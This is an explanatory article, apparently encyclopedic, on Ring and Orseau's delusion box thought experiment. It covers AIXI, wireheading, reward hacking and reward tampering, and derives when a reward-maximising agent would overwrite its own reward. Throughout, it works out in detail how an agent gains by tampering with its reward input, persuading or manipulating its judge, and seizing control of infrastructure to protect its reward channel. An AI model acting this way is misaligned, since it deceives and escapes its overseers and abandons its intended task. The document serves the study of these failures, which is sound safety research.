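# The delusion box: why reward-maximising agents take control of their own reward

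## Reward, histories and the agent AIXI

The delusion box is a thought experiment about artificial agents that can alter their own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving idealised learning agents a device that rewrites their observations before they arrive, and asked which kinds of agent would use it. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would, because it could set the device to show the highest possible reward and receive that reward regardless of how well it did its task.

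Ring and Orseau based their agent closely on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed over the following decade. AIXI cannot run on any computer, but the argument starts from it because the conclusions concern what the best possible decision-maker would do, and AIXI defines "best possible" exactly.

### Actions, observations and reward

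An agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image. The history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. In the theory, an agent is just a rule that picks the next action given the history, and the environment is everything else. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pictures the two as computer programs joined by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes its replies on the other. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent's only access to the world is through its input tape.

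In reinforcement learning, one part of each observation is a number, the reward signal, and the agent's whole task is to make the sum of these numbers large. The loop does not require a reward signal. Hutter added one because humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong.

One example is an agent that plays chess, one game after another, with one move per step. Its observation consists of the position on the board and a reward, which a judge sets to 1 at the step where the agent wins a game and to 0 at every other step. Hutter uses nearly the same example to show why an agent has to look ahead. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, since the reward for almost every move is 0. An agent that maximises its total reward over a period much longer than a game has reason to win as many games as it can,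 as fast as it can.

The designer wants the agent to win at chess, and the reward signal is a stand-in for that intended objective. The two agree as long as the agent receives a 1 exactly when it has won, but the judge's verdict has to reach the agent through something physical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe a chess agent that also receives −1 for a loss. They write that this scheme is enough to make a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but that a sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward.

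This is called wireheading, which means raising the reward signal by taking control of how reward is measured or delivered, instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is the broader term for any way of getting high reward that the designer did not intend. Suppose the judge rewarded the chess agent for every piece it captured, and the agent learned to drag out won games to capture more pieces. That would be reward hacking without wireheading, because the count is accurate but captures are the wrong thing to reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that the two problems need fundamentally different solutions.

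### AIXI

The chess agent may start out knowing nothing about the rules of chess, its opponent's strength or the judge's habits. AIXI is Hutter's proposal for how an agent in that position should act if it had unlimited computing power.

AIXI's only assumption about the environment is that it is computable, meaning that some program, given the agent's actions as input, would output the observations. (Noisy environments count as mixtures of such programs.) AIXI considers every such program. It learns only by dropping, at each step, the programs whose output disagrees with the history so far, and it keeps all the rest, however far-fetched. For example, the first time AIXI draws a game and receives 0, it drops every program in which the judge gives a reward of 1 for a draw.

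The surviving programs usually make different predictions about what comes next, so AIXI weights them by simplicity. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, which is the chance that a run of fair coin flips would spell it out. Each extra bit halves the weight. For example, in one program the judge rewards wins, and in another the judge rewards wins until the thousandth game and losses after that. Both fit a history of 999 games equally well, but the second needs extra bits to describe the exception, so it gets less weight. The weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction and is a formal version of Occam's razor.

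Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In slightly more compact notation than Hutter's, the action it takes at step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps is

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\in Q(h_m)}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The complete history $h_m$ has $m$ steps and consists of what has happened so far plus one way the rest of the agent's life could go. $Q(h_m)$ is the set of programs that would output the observations in that history if given its actions, and the last sum adds up their weights. The bracket holds the total reward from now to the end, where $r_i$ is the reward contained in the observation $o_i$. The alternating sums and maxima run in chronological order, much as a chess program searches a tree of moves and countermoves.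 The sums average over the observations the environment could produce, and the maxima choose the best action at each point. The result is the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. No agent could collect the most reward possible in every environment. Hutter's 2003 article illustrates this with a small example called HeavenHell, which has two actions and two environments. In each environment, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the environments differ only in which action does which. Whatever an uninformed agent does first, it would get 0 forever in one of them. AIXI's optimality also depends on the weights,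 and researchers have found priors, or sets of weights, with which AIXI never converges to acting optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists this problem along with possible repairs, such as adding deliberate exploration.

Nobody can build AIXI. It is only limit-computable, meaning roughly that a computer could produce a series of guesses at its next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Ring and Orseau deliberately chose an uncomputable agent because only such an agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and they needed that guarantee to discuss the theoretical limits of computable agents. If an ideal agent does something its designer would hate, the cause must be the quantity it maximises, its prior or its horizon, rather than a shallow search or sloppy inference.

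Researchers still use AIXI for this purpose. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, though they see a significant gap between the theory and current AI practice. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) refers to AIXI as an idealised optimising agent in a safety analysis.

### Ring and Orseau's general agent

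Ring and Orseau wanted to compare agents with different aims, so they needed something broader than AIXI. Apart from its sets of possible actions and observations, their agent consists of the following parts:

- A utility function $u$, which gives every history $h$ a value from 0 to 1.
- A horizon function $w(t,k)$, which sets how much the utility at step $k$ counts for an agent that is deciding at step $t$.
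- A prior $\rho$, which gives every program a number from 0 to 1 for how plausible it is, before any evidence, that this program is the true environment.

In the equations below, $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $a$, and $hao$ is $ha$ followed by the observation $o$. The history $h$ has $|h|$ steps, so the current step is $t = |h|+1$. The prior of a history, $\rho(h)$, is the sum of $\rho(q)$ over all programs $q$ consistent with it. The probability of observing $o$ after $ha$ is $\rho(o \mid ha) = \rho(hao)/\rho(ha)$, which is the share of the weight of programs consistent with $ha$ that belongs to those predicting $o$. The agent chooses its action using three equations.

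$$a_t := \arg\max_{a}\, v_t(ha) \qquad (1)$$

$$v_t(ha) := \sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao) \qquad (2)$$

$$v_t(h) := w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\, v_t(ha) \qquad (3)$$

Under equation 1, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Equation 2 defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to. Equation 3 defines the value of a history as its own utility, weighted by the horizon function, plus the value of the best action available from there. Equations 2 and 3 each use the other, so the calculation moves one step further into the future each time. With a finite horizon, the weights eventually drop to zero and the calculation ends.

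The reward-maximising agent is one setting of these parts. Split each observation $o_t$ into a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and whatever other information it contains, and let

$$u(h) = r_{|h|}$$

so that the utility of a history is simply the last reward in it. Ring and Orseau set $w(t,k) = 1$ as long as $k - t \le m$, for some constant $m$, which makes the agent count the next $m+1$ rewards in full and ignore everything later. (Their discussion also holds for other computable horizons.) If the prior gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the agent is AIXI, with a window that moves forward in place of Hutter's fixed last step.

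For the chess agent, $u(h)$ is 1 when the latest observation contains a reward of 1, and 0 otherwise. The observation also includes the board position, but $u$ does not depend on it, so the position matters only as evidence about future rewards. A designer could instead write a $u$ that checks the reported position for checkmate. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a $u$ of this kind. They also define a prediction-seeking agent and a knowledge-seeking agent by changing only $u$ and $w$.

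They set this out briefly and argued mostly informally. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) see in Orseau's agents a hint of a wide class of utility functions that he did not develop rigorously. Their paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, works out when such a generalised AIXI makes sense. In their version, a utility belongs to an entire history, which may be infinite. They show that an optimal way of acting exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Without continuity, there can be no optimal way of acting. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a utility of $1 - 1/t$. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no plan is best.

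### A worked example

Suppose each step is now a whole game of chess, and the agent has two actions, a solid opening and a gambit. The judge gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0.4 for a draw. The agent considers only two programs. In the first, which is 2 bits long, the opponent is strong, so the solid opening always draws and the gambit always loses. In the second, which is 3 bits long, the opponent is weak, so the solid opening still draws but the gambit always wins. The weights are $2^{-2} = 0.25$ and $2^{-3} = 0.125$, so before the first game the agent gives the strong opponent a probability of 0.25/0.375, or 2/3, and the weak one 1/3. Let $m = 1$, so that two games count.

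The calculation works backwards from the second game. If the agent opens the first game solidly, it draws under both programs and learns nothing. In the second game, the solid opening would give a reward of 0.4 and the gambit an expected 1/3, so the agent would play solidly again. If it opens the first game with the gambit, the result eliminates one of the programs. After a win, only the weak opponent is left and a second gambit earns 1, while after a loss, only the strong opponent is left and the agent can do no better than a draw, which earns 0.4. Equation 3 gives the totals in the last column.

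| First opening | Result | Probability | Reward now | Best expected reward next | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Draw | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Gambit | Win | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gambit | Loss | 2/3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Equation 2 averages over the results, which gives the solid opening a value of 0.8 and the gambit a value of $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.4 \approx 0.93$. By equation 1 the agent plays the gambit, even though it will probably lose the first game and its expected reward from that game is lower (0.33 against 0.4). The information it gains outweighs this difference. The recursion already includes the value of that information, so the agent needs no separate preference for exploring.

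The agent's choice depends on both the horizon and the prior. With $m = 0$, only the first game counts, and the agent plays solidly. It also plays solidly if the weak-opponent program is 4 bits long instead of 3, because the probability of a weak opponent then falls to 1/5 and the value of the gambit falls to 0.72.

Ring and Orseau also define a variant of each agent that already knows the true environment, replacing $\rho$ in equation 2 with a distribution $\mu$ that puts all its weight on the true program. Against the strong opponent, the informed agent plays solidly twice and collects 0.8, while the learning agent tries the gambit, loses, and gets 0.4. Against the weak opponent, both collect 2. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to converge to their informed counterparts in the long run, and they base several arguments on the informed agent because its behaviour is easier to determine.

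The chess is there only to help the reader follow the example. The recursion uses just a set of probabilities and the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0. If the agent had a third action that produced a reward of 1 under both programs, it would be worth 2 over the two steps, and the agent would prefer it to either opening, whether or not it involved playing chess.

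## What the delusion box is

The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them, using a program that the agent supplies. The usual theory places the agent outside its environment, with no control over how its input reaches it. Ring and Orseau considered this unrealistic. An agent in the real world will probably have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including the sensors and wires through which it learns about everything else. The box adds that control to the theory and leaves the rest unchanged.

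### The definition

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is where the task lies, so for the chess agent it contains the board, the opponent and the judge. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action now has two parts, and each observation passes through the box on its way to the agent:

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t\rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

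The ordinary part of the action, $a^e_t$, such as the choice of an opening, goes to the inner environment, which returns an inner observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program. The box runs it on $o^e_t$ and passes the result, $o_t$, to the agent. The program can compute any function from observations to observations, and the agent can send a different program at every step. The box starts with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so an agent that never changes the program receives the same observations as it would without the box.

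Equations 1 to 3 need no revision, because the box and the inner environment together form an ordinary environment, and the agent's prior includes a program that describes it. But every observation $o$ in those equations, including those in the history, is now the box's output. The utility function depends on $o^e_t$ only through $d_t$. The agent also has to learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to consider a delusion box as likely as their arguments require.

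They also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, partly for simplicity and partly to emphasise how much control an agent has over what is closest to it. The opponent and the judge therefore respond only to the chess. The assumption matters less than it might seem, at least for an agent that cannot be harmed. A judge who could read the program might try to deter the agent with a lower reward, but the box would overwrite that reward too. The judge would need another threat, such as switching the agent off.

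### Three games with the box

Suppose the chess agent faces the strong opponent, against whom the solid opening draws and the gambit loses. It plays three games, opening solidly, then with the gambit, then solidly again. Each inner observation is a pair $\langle \tilde o, r\rangle$, where $\tilde o$ is the final position and $r$ is the judge's reward. The agent could send the identity function with every action, or it could send the program

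$$d(\langle \tilde o, r\rangle) = \langle \tilde o, 1\rangle$$

which copies the position and replaces the reward with 1.

| Game | Opening | Inner observation | Received with the identity function | Received with the overwriting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid | Drawn position, 0.4 | Drawn position, 0.4 | Drawn position, 1 |
| 2 | Gambit | Lost position, 0 | Lost position, 0 | Lost position, 1 |
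| 3 | Solid | Drawn position, 0.4 | Drawn position, 0.4 | Drawn position, 1 |
| Total reward | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 |

The judge issues the same rewards whichever program the agent sends. The inner reward is the reward the evaluator issues, and the observed reward is the reward that reaches the agent. The reward-maximising agent's utility is the observed reward, so it values the three games at 3 if it sends the overwriting program, which is the most any agent could get from three games. With that program, it would get 3 even if it resigned every game on the first move.

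The overwriting program leaves the agent's other information intact. After the second game the agent can see that it lost, and if it has learned the judge's rule, it can work out that the inner reward was 0. Before overwriting $r$, the program could even copy it into the other information. Ring and Orseau use an arrangement like this when they study agents that can be destroyed. "Delusion" is therefore slightly misleading, because the agent itself supplied the program and has no false belief about the chess. Only the reward entry is wrong, and the utility function counts that entry wherever it came from.

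This works because the reward is a separate entry in the observation. If a reward function instead calculates the reward from the same observations the agent relies on, an agent that fakes them may lose information it needs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this somewhat weakens the agent's reason to tamper. A chess agent whose utility depended on the reported position would have to fake the position, and could then no longer follow the game.

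### Where the idea came from

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the reward centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats kept pressing it and neglected to eat. The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the experiments for a reward-maximising agent, since in both cases an action raises the reward directly. An agent with no reward signal has nothing exactly like the rat's electrode, but Hibbard suggests that the box is the natural way to extend the word "wireheading" to such agents.

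Hutter himself raised the problem for AIXI in 2003. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback" where there are no humans to manipulate. He added that AIXI would probably resist because hacking would be unlikely to help it survive in the long term, and compared this to how most people avoid hard drugs.

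The comparison works only if hacking loses the agent enough future reward. AIXI values survival only as a way to get more reward. For example, a hacked reward of 1 per step for 100 steps totals 100, while an honest reward of 0.4 per step for 200 steps totals 80, so AIXI would choose the hack even if it halved its life. Hutter's later work is less reassuring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in how its own reward is provided.

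In January 2005 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) wrote a mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, about how to prove that an AI system would stay friendly to humans. He used AIXI to illustrate a proof that would not help. Even if somebody proved that a self-improving version of AIXI would always maximise its reward channel, the system might redefine "reward channel" to mean an internal counter that it could easily increase, instead of the button its designers had attached to it. The theorem would still hold. Yudkowsky also argued that, even if everything worked as Hutter specified, AIXI would reshape the future to keep its reward channel at the maximum and would take nothing else into account, including human lives. This argument goes further than the three chess games. The box explains why an agent would stop caring about its task, but Yudkowsky also worried about what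 the agent would do to the world to protect its control of the reward.

His post gave no derivation. Ring and Orseau presented theirs in August 2011 at the fourth conference on Artificial General Intelligence, in Mountain View, California. It also covered agents that do not maximise reward. In their companion paper at the same conference, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the environment can read but not change the agent's code. The two papers together won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

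### Self-delusion, wireheading, reward tampering and reward hacking

Researchers use four terms for this family of behaviours, though not always in the same way. Self-delusion means that an agent deliberately alters its own observations, whether or not this raises its reward. Wireheading and reward hacking concern reward and don't require false observations. For example, a chess agent that bribed the judge would be wireheading, but it would receive an accurate report of the verdict it had paid for.

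Reward tampering is close to wireheading. Everitt and colleagues define it as inappropriate influence on the reward process, which consists of the program that calculates the reward, the equipment that collects its input data, and any means users have of updating the program. They call the delusion box problem "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function) and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function itself. Their definition depends on what the agent interferes with, whereas wireheading as defined here requires the agent's reward to go up. So an agent that stops its users from correcting a faulty reward function is tampering, even if its reward stays the same.

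*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes in more detail where an agent can interfere. It divides the chain from the world to the reward into observation, belief and reward. At each of these three stages, the agent can change either the current value or the rule that produces it, which makes six kinds of wireheading. For example, a cleaning robot that gets more reward the less dirt there is could feed itself images of a clean floor, or alter its sensors so that every floor looks clean. It could edit its stored belief about the dirt, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs. It could also overwrite the reward stored in its memory, or rewrite the function that calculates the reward.

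The way the designers calculate the robot's reward determines which of these changes would raise it. If the environment issues the reward directly, false images don't raise it. False images can raise the reward if it depends on the images, and false beliefs can raise it if it depends on the beliefs. The program that overwrites only the reward counts as a change to the reward signal. A program that also faked the position would change the observation signal as well.

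Majha and colleagues tested four of the six changes, omitting the two that involve beliefs. They used a computable approximation of AIXI in simulated grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agent could earn reward by finding a dispenser, but each grid also contained a tile that made one of the changes when the agent stepped on it. The tile for the reward signal, for example, set all later rewards to about $10^{16}$. The agent sometimes missed the opportunity, but consistently took it when it could plan far enough ahead. This confirms that a planner built to maximise reward will wirehead when it can see how. It is weaker evidence that an agent would find a way on its own, because the experimenters had reduced the process to walking to a tile.

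### Some hard cases

Ring and Orseau introduce the delusion box with the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. This example involves no delusion, because the robot really is moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and the reward function measures both correctly. It is reward hacking and none of the other three, because the designer wanted exploration but rewarded something else.

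A cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt has a reason to cover its camera. If it does, all four terms apply, even though it has not touched any code and the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues handle this case by considering only the features of the world that matter for the task. Normally the image depends on how much dirt there is, though the designer intends some variation in that dependence because the robot has to be able to turn its head. Covering the lens breaks the dependence. Whether a movement counts as tampering therefore depends on what the designer intended, not just on the physical facts. If the reward came from a separate camera on the ceiling, a robot that covered its own camera would blind itself and gain nothing.

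Researchers disagree about how to classify a similar case, in which a robot gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* lists this under reward hacking rather than empirical demonstrations of wireheading. The gripper's behaviour would count as input tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the image no longer depended in the intended way on whether the gripper was holding anything.

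Suppose the chess agent talks the judge into scoring its draws as wins. The agent has acted only through $a^e_t$, and $d_t$ is still the identity function. The inner reward has gone up, and the observed reward still equals it. The agent has wireheaded by taking control of the person who measures its reward, but it has not deluded itself. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, distinguishes "self-delusion" from "corrupting the reward generator" and notes that people call both wireheading.

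Persuasion is difficult to classify because an agent is supposed to influence its evaluator in some ways. A good move should please the judge, and perhaps a good explanation of a strange move should too. Hibbard proposes comparing how highly people would value the same history by the standards they had before the agent acted and by the standards they had afterwards. If the value is higher by the later standards, the agent has changed the people as well as the world they are judging. This test detects an agent that makes its evaluators easier to please, but by itself it would also flag a teacher who helped someone appreciate chess, so it cannot fully separate manipulation from education.

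Human cases are harder still to classify, because nobody designed the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest that people build virtual reality devices partly to fool their own reward functions into responding as if the user were somewhere more interesting. Watching a film is a milder example, in which the viewer chooses to replace the sight of a dull room with other images and is frightened or delighted by events that are not happening. This is self-delusion in the sense used here, even though the viewer, like the chess agent, knows what is going on. But calling it reward hacking or tampering requires an intended objective. One can argue for those terms if evolution counts as the designer and pleasure as the reward signal, but if the viewer simply wanted to see the film, watching it achieves the objective.

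The formal definition has a clear boundary between the inner environment and the box, but a cinema has no such boundary, because the screen is one more object in the room and looking at it is an ordinary action.

A drug that produces pleasure acts on the reward more directly. Everitt and colleagues group such drugs with the rats' electrodes, as tampering with the reward function rather than its inputs. A drug that improved someone's mood but left their perception intact would resemble the program that overwrites only $r$, while a hallucinogen would change $\tilde o$ as well. Ring and Orseau also make the comparison with drug use, but point out that their reward-maximising agent, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

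### How usage varies

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" for both reward gaming, which exploits errors in a reward model, and reward tampering, which bypasses or changes the model. Majha and colleagues distinguish wireheading from "specification gaming", which exploits flaws in the design of the reward function, and conjecture that every case of misalignment is one or the other. Within one paper, Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from reward tampering and later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming.

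Sources disagree most about whether using a delusion box counts as wireheading. Hibbard regards it as the model case. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "wireheading" only for rewriting the source code of the reward function and lists input tampering separately, so by its definition an agent that uses a delusion box is not wireheading. This difference affects how to read safety claims, because a designer who made the reward function's code impossible to alter would have prevented wireheading in the survey's sense, but the agent could still tamper with its input by covering the camera.

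## Why a reward-maximising agent uses the box

Ring and Orseau claim in their Statement 1 that the reward-maximising agent will use the delusion box to maximise its utility. In their argument, the agent can either have the box overwrite its reward or leave the box alone and work for whatever reward the inner environment gives. By equation 1, the agent does whichever has the higher expected value.

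The comparison has four premises:

- The reward is part of the observation, and the agent's utility is the observed reward.
- The box can replace that reward with any allowed value, including the maximum of 1.
- Without the box, the agent expects an average reward per step of $\bar r$, which is less than 1.
- The agent believes with probability $P(DB)$ that the box exists.

The first premise comes from the definition of the agent and the second from the definition of the box. The other two depend on the task and on what the agent has experienced so far. $P(DB)$ is the share of the surviving programs' weight held by programs that contain a box. The agent doesn't need a concept of a box for this, because Equation 2 uses only the probability that a reward of 1 follows a given action. The calculation is the same whether a program produces that reward through a device on the wire or through a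 judge with strange tastes.

### Deriving the threshold

If the agent uses the box and the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If there is no box, it receives something, but Ring and Orseau's bound gives it no credit for this. So the average value per step of using the box satisfies

$$v(\text{box}) > P(DB)\cdot 1$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns $\bar r$ in a world that has a box. For a world without one, the bound allows honest work to earn as much as 1:

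$$v(\text{no box}) < P(DB)\,\bar r + \big(1-P(DB)\big)\cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)$$

The agent is sure to prefer the box once the lower bound on the first value exceeds the upper bound on the second:

$$\begin{aligned} P(DB) &> 1 - P(DB)\,(1-\bar r)\\ P(DB)\,(2-\bar r) &> 1\\ P(DB) &> \frac{1}{2-\bar r} \end{aligned}$$

Equation 3 sums $m+1$ rewards instead of averaging them, but this multiplies both sides by the same number, so it doesn't change the comparison.

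| Honest reward $\bar r$ | Threshold $1/(2-\bar r)$ | Threshold if honest work earns $\bar r$ in every world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The more reward the agent earns without the box, the more confident it must be that the box exists before it will try to use it. The chess agent that draws every game against the strong opponent has $\bar r = 0.4$, so it uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 0.625.

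The bound assumes that honest work earns a reward of 1 in every world without a box. For the chess agent, this means winning every game in those worlds, although it only draws in the others. If honest work instead earns $\bar r$ everywhere, the agent uses the box as soon as $P(DB) > \bar r$, which gives the last column. This correction is tiny for an agent that already does well. The bound also assumes that trying to use a missing box earns nothing, which makes a much larger difference. Both assumptions favour honest work, so the threshold is sufficient but not necessary. Ring and Orseau say only that the agent uses the box no later than when $P(DB)$ passes the threshold.

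Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the two inequalities and notes that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. One gap is that they compare two fixed plans, whereas the agent chooses again at every step. This gap is easy to close for the informed agent, which knows that the box exists. With the box, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. No plan can do better, and any plan with an expected reward below 1 at some step within the horizon does worse. The difficulties all concern what the learning agent comes to believe.

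The argument also applies to agents other than AIXI. Hibbard points out that it works for any prior, because it doesn't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel Machine would not prevent the agent from using the box. The Gödel Machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Requiring this proof doesn't rule out using the box, because using the box does increase the agent's utility. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel strictly dominates doing the task.

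### What a failed attempt costs

A simpler comparison shows how low the threshold can go. It is an illustration and does not come from Ring and Orseau's paper. Suppose honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, and an attempt to use a box that doesn't exist costs the agent $c$, so that it earns $\bar r - c$. Trying the box is better when

$$\begin{aligned} P(DB)\cdot 1 + \big(1-P(DB)\big)(\bar r - c) &> \bar r\\ P(DB)\,(1-\bar r + c) &> c\\ P(DB) &> \frac{c}{1-\bar r + c} \end{aligned}$$

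With $\bar r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent tries the box if it thinks the chance of one is above 0.5, compared with 0.91 under the original bound.

In the formal model, $c$ may be zero. Each action has two parts, so the agent can send the overwriting program and play its best move in the same step. If there is no box and the environment ignores the program, the move still earns $\bar r$. Any probability above zero that the box exists is then enough for the agent to try it. Ring and Orseau say that these agents "have nothing to lose by using the delusion box", but their stated reason is that the agents are immortal. A physical machine would usually have something to lose, since tampering takes time and the operators might notice.

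The calculation so far also ignores what the agent learns from an attempt. It can try the box once, see whether the reward becomes 1, and go back to work if it doesn't. Suppose that one attempt settles the matter and that $n$ steps count, including the one in which the agent tries. Success then gains $1-\bar r$ in each of the $n$ steps, while failure costs $c$ once, so the agent tries the box when

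$$P(DB) > \frac{c}{n(1-\bar r)+c}$$

With $\bar r = 0.9$, $c = 0.1$ and $n = 100$, the threshold is just under 1%. If the agent loses its whole reward for a step when an attempt fails, then $c = 0.9$ and the threshold is still only about 8%. The chess agent played the gambit for the same reason.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes this motive in a more realistic setting, where a human operator watches an agent and types its reward at a keyboard. The agent's experience fits a model in which the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard. It may also fit a more benign model, in which wireheading would earn little because it would not satisfy the operator. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying wireheading, because it could find out which model was right and change its strategy accordingly. The paper proposes an agent that judges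 an action by the most pessimistic of the models it takes seriously. If those included the benign model, the agent would see little value in wireheading.

### If honest work already earns 1

When $\bar r = 1$, the threshold is also 1, and no probability can exceed it. The chess agent that always beats the weak opponent with its gambit therefore has no reason to use the box or to avoid it. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties lexicographically, taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order, so the choice would depend on how the actions were numbered.

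This is hard to turn into a safeguard. A designer could give the chess agent a reward of 1 for every game, whatever the result, but the agent would then have no reason to win. And even an agent with a perfect record can't be sure that the record will continue, because AIXI always gives some weight to programs in which the judge stops giving rewards at the next game.

AIXI is similarly uncertain about whether the box will keep working. When honest work yields a reward of almost 1, the agent chooses whichever source of reward it considers more reliable. This is often the box, because the overwritten reward doesn't depend on the opponent or the judge.

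### If using the box is costly

A penalty matters to the agent only if it lowers the observed reward, and a working box would overwrite any penalty. The agent can therefore lose only the reward from the steps before the box works.

Suppose the agent is certain that it can gain control of its reward, but only after $s$ steps in which it receives none. It will take control if $n - s > n\bar r$, or equivalently $s < n(1-\bar r)$. If the honest reward averages $\bar r = 0.9$ per step and the horizon is $n = 100$ steps, the agent would spend up to 9 steps gaining control. With $\bar r = 0.4$, it would spend up to 59. A high honest reward and a short horizon both make tampering less attractive, but for any fixed $s$ and any $\bar r$ below 1, tampering is worthwhile if the horizon is long enough.

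*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests that, outside the model, successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. That would put it out of reach of a weak agent. If a powerful agent with a long horizon pursued it, the effects would extend beyond the agent itself and create the danger that Yudkowsky described, in which the agent reshapes the world to protect its reward channel.

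### If reward has no upper limit

If reward has no maximum, the agent has no best program to send to the box, because another program could always give it a larger reward. Wyeth and Hutter's agent with the button has the same problem, because waiting one more step is always better.

Unbounded reward causes a separate problem, with or without the box. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, the mathematician Peter de Blanc (2009) considered an agent with a prior like Solomonoff's and a computable utility function that depends on its perceptions and has no upper bound. He showed that such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. Roughly, as programs get longer, the largest numbers they can produce grow much faster than their simplicity weights shrink, so the sums don't converge. Removing the limit on reward would therefore not make the agent leave the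 box alone, because expected utility would no longer determine what it should do. De Blanc thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest repair.

In practice the number format limits how large the reward can be, and a higher limit strengthens the incentive to use the box. If the largest possible reward is $R$ instead of 1, the one-step comparison becomes $P(DB) > c/(R-\bar r+c)$. With $R = 10^{16}$ and a failed attempt that lowers the reward by $c = 100$, a probability of about $10^{-14}$ is enough for the agent to try the box.

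### Whether the agent would find the box

The agent's belief in the box is the premise that needs the most defence, and Ring and Orseau assume it. Hibbard writes that the agent can push this belief, $P(DB)$, arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. But an agent that maximises expected reward explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward.

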